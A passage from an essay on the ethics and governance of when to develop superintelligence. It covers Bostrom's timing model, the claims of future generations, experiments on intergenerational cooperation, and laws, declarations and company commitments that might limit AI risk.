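| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

The longest waits make sense when the starting risk is high and safety work moves at a moderate pace, because very fast work makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow work reduces the risk too little to justify one.

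Discounting at 3 per cent makes 1,400 years of expected life worth about 33 and 40 years worth about 18. If safety never improved, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent, because the danger is immediate and most of the gain is centuries away. In the earlier example, discounting made Fast look better because Fast's danger was distant. The effect can also reverse here if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people want the better years to start soon.

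### Who among the living gains from speed

Remaining life expectancy varies widely around the average of 40 years. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. A person with five years left would gain life expectancy from a launch with any risk of death below 80 per cent, but someone with 60 years left should refuse a risk above 25 per cent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and some of them would not live to see a later one. Giving priority to the worse-off therefore shortens the best delay.

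The delay would be longer under what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view of who is worse off. On this view, a person who has lived about 70 years has had a full life, and further years add little. Old people would therefore gain little from a launch, while young people would risk losing decades. Bostrom rejects this view because he suspects that people confuse age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

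The priority goes to the worse-off among living people. If later generations also count, the worst-off may be people born after a disaster, and a government that gave them priority would want a longer delay.

### Short pauses, and what the model leaves out

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers build a system capable of general intelligence, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore does not conclude that developers should simply hurry. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for the first few months, at 25 per cent a year for the next year, and at 5 per cent or less after that. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best pause before release is 1.3 years, just long enough to cover the two periods of faster progress.

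A badly designed pause might do more harm than good. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists ways it could fail, such as driving the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or letting computing power accumulate so that progress is explosive once the pause ends. The pause could also become permanent.

Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves out later generations and digital minds. He also treats the launch as a single event whose date somebody controls. In the accompanying forum discussion, he says he would not defend caring only about living people as the correct view. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated morality, and so worth examining separately.

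The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that this is a good enough excuse. He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first, because policymakers may act on it before anyone writes the other half. He also objects that Bostrom measures the length and quality of people's lives instead of asking what they want. He thinks few people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess, and a survey might prove him wrong. Regardless of that guess, Haggstrom thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. Requiring this would answer many living people's complaints but give later generations no say.

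A reader in the forum discussion asks what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned the same way. One of them might have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and nobody would be alive now. Under Bostrom's first model, a generation with 40 years left would take the gamble only if the chance of success were above about 3 per cent. But a generation that took it at 4 per cent would very probably have ended human history for its own benefit, and it is hard to see how its successors could have wanted it to follow that rule.

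Another reader doubts that people care much about the distant future, citing research by Schubert and colleagues, who found that people do not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Bostrom himself says that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might be born in future millennia. The first reader replies to Bostrom that governments plan for climate change decades ahead and store nuclear waste for much longer. All three are describing how much people care about future generations, which may differ from what people owe them.

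The 97 per cent limit is troubling even if only people alive today count. Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the share of people whom the launch is expected to kill. If it killed 97 per cent of people at random and the rest lived another 1,400 years, average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42. Judged beforehand, the launch would slightly improve everyone's prospects, even though it would kill nearly all of them.

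### What changes when later people count

Later people can be added to Bostrom's first model. Suppose that if humanity survives, another thousand generations follow, each as large as the present population, and each person lives for 80 years. That makes 80,000 years of later life for every person now alive. If superintelligence does nothing for those later lives, launching it is worthwhile only if

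(1 − x) × (1,400 + 80,000) > 40 + 80,000,

so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97.1 per cent to about 1.7 per cent. But superintelligence might also do later people a great deal of good.

| Effect of superintelligence on later people | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7% |
| Removes a 10% chance of extinction from other causes | 11.5% |
| Makes every later life twice as good | 50.4% |

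All these figures compare a launch now with no launch ever. Comparing a launch now with a delayed one gives a very different result. Suppose later lives would be twice as good, and later people would lose nothing from a ten-year wait. About 22 per cent of people now alive would die during the wait, and each living person would lose roughly 300 years of expected life. Reducing the risk by only about 0.2 percentage points would make up for this loss, because so many later lives depend on the launch going well.

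This argument for waiting works only if the wait ends. Suppose a ten-year pause would reduce the risk from 10 per cent to 9, but might turn into a permanent ban. On the same figures, the pause would be a mistake if the chance of its becoming permanent were more than about 2 per cent. Bostrom's worry about permanent bans is therefore even more serious if we count later people than if we count only the living.

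### Economic growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should use AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year, each year of using it carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and people at first value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. As they get richer, they gain less from another year of growth but would still lose their lives in an extinction. They should stop when a year of life becomes worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from a 1 per cent risk of extinction then equals the gain from 10 per cent growth. If η, the measure of how quickly extra income loses value, is 1, they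 should continue for 40 years. They would have a one in three chance of going extinct in that time, and would be about 55 times as rich if they survived. If η is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4 per cent.

If the extra wealth lasts, the number of later people does not affect this calculation, because the same people would either gain the wealth or never live. But Jones finds that a society should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces mortality, since extra years of life do not lose value as extra income does. Halving everyone's death rate would double the remaining years of people now alive, who might accept up to a 50 per cent risk in exchange. But if the world can hold only a fixed number of people, longer lives mean fewer births. A stable population of 8 billion has 100 million births a year if people live for 80 years, and fewer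 than 6 million if they live for 1,400. The total number of years lived stays the same, so someone who counts later people equally has much less reason to accept the risk.

### Whether faster progress is safer

Growth may also reduce danger. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could end civilisation but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing this. Faster growth might shorten this period and so improve the chance of long-run survival, even if it raised the risk at first. Aschenbrenner has since developed the argument with the economist Philip Trammell. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that they separate risk that builds up with time from risk that comes with progress.

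Whether speed helps depends largely on whether the risk builds up over time or comes with each new invention. Suppose humanity needs a hundred years to get through the dangerous period, with a 0.2 per cent risk each year from technologies that already exist. The total risk is about 18 per cent, and getting through in 50 years would reduce it to less than 10 per cent. Now suppose the danger comes from a hundred new inventions, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total is again about 18 per cent, however quickly they are developed. If developers hurried by testing less, and this doubled the danger of each invention, the total would rise to about 33 per cent.

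The case for speed therefore holds only if haste does not make each advance much more dangerous. Richer societies must also spend enough of their wealth on safety, which the short-sighted voters and politicians whom Porter and Gibbons describe might not support. Finally, the dangerous period must end, and it might not if growth spread a cheap method of altering viruses.

Slowing down has a similar weakness, because a month of delay helps only if someone uses it to make AI safer. Gan considers a leading company that would need 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent, a figure from forecasters at the AI Futures Project. A regulator wants to limit the risk to about 1 per cent a month and to delay no stage by more than a year, the estimated time a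 rival would need to catch up.

Without additional protection, the most advanced system would be 57 times as dangerous as this limit allows, so researchers would have to halve its danger nearly six times. That would take about 17 of the 30 months available, even if the company put all its computing power into safety research. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no policy could satisfy both limits.

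One policy that could satisfy them is to do only safety research at first and then develop the AI on the original schedule. Computing power in the scenario quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late can repeat the original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. If safety research is only just productive enough for this to work, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 8 per cent, and customers lose about 13 per cent of the value of the company's services over five years. These figures rest on judgements, since nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Bostrom's waiting times depend on the same unknown.

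### Claims to the benefits of AI

Later people may also have a claim to the good that AI can do. In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies should not be free to reserve their systems for people who can pay. The systems learn from writing, images and research that the public has produced over centuries, and the law already returns such work to the public when patents and copyrights expire. Crowcroft and colleagues compare AI to public libraries. They also fear that unlimited use would consume enough energy to damage living conditions for future generations, so the right they propose would guarantee fair access today while limiting energy use. One rule they suggest for sharing access is max-min fairness, which, like maximin, makes the smallest share as large as possible.

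The evidence offered that access will run short is weak, because it assumes that nearly 1.5 billion phone users might each make 60 AI requests a second at peak times. The argument from public knowledge is better and applies well to later generations. Most of the people who produced that knowledge are dead, so it is largely an inheritance, and the living have no obviously better claim to it than their successors.

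A claim to share in something that exists does not establish a duty to build it, though. Under Rawls's savings principle, the living owe later people just institutions, not all the wealth that AI might bring. The case for a duty to develop medicine is stronger because medicine meets a basic need. If living people could safely develop a cure for a painful inherited disease and chose never to do so, people born with the disease in 2200 could reasonably object.

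Future people would have much less reason to object to a delay than to a ban that nobody could lift. If a cure for Alzheimer's disease arrives in 2060 instead of 2040, it will come too late for many people who are now in middle age. Someone born in 2200 will have the cure available all her life either way. Her claim to the benefits of AI therefore counts against such a ban, but hardly at all against 20 more years of testing.

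## Who could make the limit binding

A limit on the risk that AI may impose on future people works only while living people keep to it. The future people it protects cannot vote, sue or retaliate if someone breaks it.

The limit also has to survive every later government. Suppose a parliament adopts one, and each new parliament, elected every five years, has a 2 per cent chance of repealing it. Over the 120 years before the second generation in the example, the chance of repeal is about 38 per cent. If a parliament repeals the limit and then permits something irreversible, the second generation will have to live with the result, even if every earlier parliament kept the limit and a later one restores it.

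Living people would therefore have to enforce the limit against themselves, and several experiments have tested when people do this.

### Experiments on leaving enough for the next group

In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) put people into groups of five, called generations. The first group had a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, all later groups got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 per cent chance of another. Each member always earned the most by taking 20, because nobody gained from what later groups received.

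When people chose individually, 68 per cent took no more than their fair share of 10 units. But of the 18 games that continued to a second generation, only four still had a full pool. Two had a full pool in the third generation, and none did in the fourth. A few greedy people were enough to cause this. If three members take 10 units and two take 20, the group takes 70 in total and the pool is gone.

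In another 20 games, each member proposed an amount and everyone received the median of the five proposals. The same three moderate and two greedy members would each get 10, and the pool would refill. All 20 pools lasted until their games ended. A selfish voter would still propose 20, so the method depends on most people caring about later groups.

The result also depends on the vote binding everyone. When it bound only three members and let the other two take what they liked, most pools failed. Hauser and colleagues simulated longer games from the participants' real choices. After 15 generations, 84 per cent of pools survived if the vote bound everyone, but only 1.5 per cent survived if it bound only three of the five members. Even with everyone bound, that works out to about 1.2 per cent of pools failing in each generation, and at that rate fewer than a third would last for 100 generations.

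A limit on AI that binds only some companies or countries resembles the partial vote. It may be even weaker, since one developer outside the limit could cause a catastrophe alone.

In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) ran a similar game with 415 people and a threshold of 40 units. Groups refilled the pool 16.7 per cent of the time without voting and 87.5 per cent of the time with it. When people knew only that the threshold lay between 30 and 50, the figures were 23.1 and 84.6 per cent. This is encouraging for AI, where nobody knows exactly how much risk is too much. But Hauser worked on both studies, and each version of the later game began with only ten pools.

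The later study also helps explain why voting works. In a simulation with the known threshold, Balmford and colleagues applied the median rule to choices that people had made without a vote. Only 33 per cent of groups refilled the pool, compared with 90 per cent when they used the proposals of people who had voted. So most of the improvement came from people asking for less when they knew the result would bind everyone in their group. The study also cites earlier work in which electing representatives to make the decision reduced cooperation. That is a reason for caution, because most democracies would set a limit on AI through elected representatives.

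Punishment seems to work less well than voting. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) let people punish members of their own generation and found that this was only partly successful.

### Giving one person the job of representing later people

Voting doesn't help later people if most voters are selfish. In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) tested another approach on 180 Japanese students in groups of three. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money, which were 3,600 and 2,700 yen for the first group. Taking the larger sum reduced both of the next group's options by 900 yen. In some groups, one member was told to negotiate on behalf of later groups, although that member's pay, like everyone else's, depended on the present group's choice.

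Groups without a negotiator chose the smaller, sustainable sum in 7 of 25 cases (28 per cent), compared with 21 of 35 (60 per cent) for groups with one. The negotiators also seem to have persuaded others, as about 54 per cent of their fellow members came to favour the sustainable choice, compared with 28 per cent of people in groups without a negotiator.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 60 groups belonged to only 12 chains, and each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so their decisions were not independent. Kamijo and colleagues acknowledge that students may have wanted to please the professors running the experiment, and that the students could see members of the "future generation" in the waiting room. Only one of the seven chains with negotiators made the sustainable choice all five times, which matters a great deal for an irreversible danger because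 one bad choice is enough to cause it.

Later results are mixed. Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2016), in *Intergenerational sustainability and the degree of capitalism in the society*, repeated the game with 504 people in Bangladesh. The negotiator made no difference in Dhaka. In rural villages, 36 of 42 groups with a negotiator chose sustainably, compared with 31 of 42 without one, a difference that could be due to chance. In a survey experiment in Taiwan, Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, found that people were 11 per cent more likely to choose a carbon tax after imagining themselves as members of a future generation. Choosing a tax in a survey costs nothing, though, and they also mention a study in which a similar exercise did not make people more willing to donate to environmental groups.

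A representative may also favour some future people over others. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* (2025) reports two studies, together involving more than 3,000 participants, in which people made sustainable choices more often when these would benefit future members of their own group. One of the studies compared Japan with China. A national representative for future generations might therefore press for safeguards at home but care less about the risks that the country's AI companies impose on future people in other countries.

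### Laws and declarations on future generations

*Artificial General Intelligence and Planetary Justice* (2025) recommends advisory councils or constitutional mechanisms to represent future generations in decisions about AI. A council would resemble the negotiator in Kamijo's game, while a constitutional rule could be more like Hauser's binding vote. Governments have tried versions of both, mostly in environmental policy.

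Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has shown how the rights of living people can protect future people. The country's 2019 climate law required emissions to fall 55 per cent below the 1990 level by 2030, but set out too little about the years after that. In March 2021, ruling on complaints from young people and others, the court reasoned that the constitution commits Germany to climate neutrality, so the country can emit only a limited amount more carbon dioxide. If it emitted most of this by 2030, the state would then have to restrict driving, heating and manufacturing sharply. The court concluded that the law already threatened the complainants' future freedom. It gave parliament until the end of 2022 to correct the law, and within months parliament raised the 2030 target to 65 per cent.

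The complainants succeeded because they were alive and expected to face the restrictions themselves. The court accepted that the state has a duty to protect future generations, but held that people not yet born have no constitutional rights that anyone can enforce now.

To use the ruling against an AI permit, a complainant would have to show that the permit makes severe restrictions on her own later freedom practically unavoidable. Publishing the virus method might qualify, because of the monitoring that every later government would have to pay for. But the court had an estimate, in tonnes, of how much carbon dioxide Germany could still emit, and nobody has a comparable figure for AI. The constitutional right to life would be a more natural basis for a case about extinction, since the main harm would not be a restriction on freedom.

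Parliament can also loosen limits it has tightened. In 2024 it changed the climate law so that the responsible ministry no longer had to produce an immediate plan when a sector such as transport missed its yearly target.

Wales has a permanent representative for future people, a commissioner established by its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015. The Act requires public bodies, including councils and health boards, to set long-term objectives and take reasonable steps to meet them. The commissioner reviews their work and makes recommendations, which the bodies must try to follow unless they have a good reason not to. In 2019, parents tried to use the Act to stop a school closure, but failed because the judge considered its duties too general for individuals to enforce. The Act could affect how a Welsh hospital uses AI, but it does not bind the company that develops the system.

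The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which a group of legal experts adopted in 2023, go much further. They would require states to regulate, and where appropriate ban, research that poses a foreseeable and substantial risk to future people's rights. Their examples are genetic engineering and geoengineering, but dangerous AI research would fit the description. The experts present the principles as an interpretation of existing law, which no state has to accept but a judge may find persuasive.

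The General Assembly adopted the UN Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, so the declaration has the political support that the experts lack, but its commitments are general and not legally binding. It calls for responsible use of technology but sets no limit on any risk. Governments are due to review their progress in 2028.

The European Commission's *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* followed on 5 March 2026. Calea Europeană's *Prima strategie a UE privind echitatea intergenrațională* reports that the strategy lists AI among the challenges affecting present and future generations. The planned actions are much broader than AI: a fairness index, training in long-term thinking for officials, a forum on population change and a project for local authorities. The strategy is a statement of policy, so nobody can sue a company for ignoring it.

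The Good Lobby's *Europe's first intergenerational fairness strategy falls short on action* (2026) praises the strategy for recognising that today's choices shape later people's opportunities but finds too little concrete action in it. According to the strategy, more than a third of EU members mention future generations in their constitutions or have institutions to protect them. FRFG (2026), a German foundation for the rights of future generations, objects that this figure doesn't show how many constitutions mention them or in what words. The wording matters because a court may not be able to apply a phrase in a preamble.

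In October the EU's Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, called for fairness between generations to become a measurable principle in all EU policy (EESC, *Measuring and embedding intergenerational fairness in EU policymaking*, 2026). A week later the Commission launched a pledge that anyone may sign. Signatories might, for example, improve access to sports facilities (The Brussels Times, *EU launches new pledge to address intergenerational fairness, future inequality*, 2026). The Commission also published the promised index, from which voters could learn that their country is neglecting later people. But a yearly score would be a poor guide to a small chance of catastrophe, because it could keep improving until the catastrophe happened.

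| Measure | Does it cover technology? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| German ruling, 2021 | Only emissions so far | Living people whose own rights are at stake |
| Welsh Act, 2015 | Only through the work of public bodies | A commissioner recommends; courts have done little |
| Maastricht Principles, 2023 | Yes, including dangerous research | Nobody directly |
| UN Declaration, 2024 | In general terms | Nobody; governments review progress |
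| EU strategy, 2026 | Includes AI among the challenges | Nobody; the Commission reports on progress |

### What AI companies and governments have accepted

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety plans and risk reports, which outsiders can check. But the company had written the pledge itself and could remove it when circumstances changed.

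The change resembles what happened under Hauser's partial vote, where someone willing to leave enough for later groups had less reason to do so if others would empty the pool anyway. A pause by one company might achieve little if its rivals continued, so the case for pausing is much stronger when the same rule binds all of them.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 includes more companies. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Developers elsewhere have not signed. An auditor can also check whether a company follows its own rules without asking whether those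 rules allow too much risk.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and explain why such a promise is hard to believe. A public promise binds a government mainly because breaking it would damage the government's reputation. A government may accept that damage to gain the power that AI could bring, and the people in office by then may not share the aims of those who made the promise. Both difficulties are worse when the promise is to future people, because they cannot watch for signs of bad faith and respond, as a rival state can. People born in 2200 will learn of a broken promise too late to do anything about it.

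Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious harm to public health, safety or society as a whole. An accompanying voluntary code of practice covers loss of human control and help with biological weapons. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Since then it has also been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

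The Commission could fine a company with a turnover of €50 billion up to €1.5 billion, but the company might earn more than that by releasing a dangerous model before its rivals. The Commission's power to order a model's withdrawal is more useful, provided it acts before the company publishes the weights. The Commission also has no power over a model that a foreign company never offers in Europe, even if an accident with that model would harm Europeans.

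None of these arrangements gives people not yet born a claim of their own. Future people share the protection that living people get against a catastrophe in the near future, but they get much less protection against dangers that would arise only later. An AI system that was safe for 80 years and then made a dictatorship impossible to remove could pass an audit this year. The phrase "society as a whole" could include the people of 2200, and the Commission could ask developers to assess such long-term effects, but the Act does not clearly require the Commission to ask.

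### The problem of binding successors

A government could make a limit last by making it very hard to repeal. But the people who adopt it may be wrong, and their successors would then have to live with the mistake. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. He calculated that most of the adults who had adopted it would be dead by then. Madison replied that frequent expiry would make government unstable. He also thought that the living owe something in return for improvements they inherit.

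The American constitution contained a clear example of what Jefferson feared. Until 1808 it barred Congress from banning the import of slaves and barred any amendment that would have removed this protection. These clauses bound the framers' successors and did great harm to people who had no say in them.

The most reliable way to bind a successor is to remove the option. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee and discuss hardware that would prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities. If every advanced chip in the world had such a restriction, a later parliament could not choose Fast just by changing the law. But if only a more capable system could stop a pandemic, people might need years to build chips without the restriction. Using an AI system to enforce the limit forever would be worse, because that would itself be a form of lock-in.

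Mistakenly limiting an irreversible step usually does less damage than mistakenly allowing one, because later people can lift a ban more easily than they can remove a dangerous system. This is a good reason to make such limits harder to repeal than ordinary laws, but not to make them permanent, since a ban that nobody could lift would harm later people far more than a delay would.

One possible compromise is Sweden's method of changing its constitution, which requires parliament to approve an amendment twice, with a general election in between. Suppose a limit on AI had the same protection, each parliament still had a 2 per cent chance of voting for repeal, and the next parliament confirmed half of those votes. The chance of repeal within 120 years would fall from 38 per cent to about 21 per cent. Voters would also have time to hear the evidence, and people who wanted a useful system would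 wait a few years instead of losing it forever.

The delay would be harmful in an emergency, and an exception for emergencies would give governments an easy way around the rule. An election between the votes also offers little protection against an interest that all living people share. The first generation gains from Fast either way, so it would have the same reason to vote for repeal the second time.
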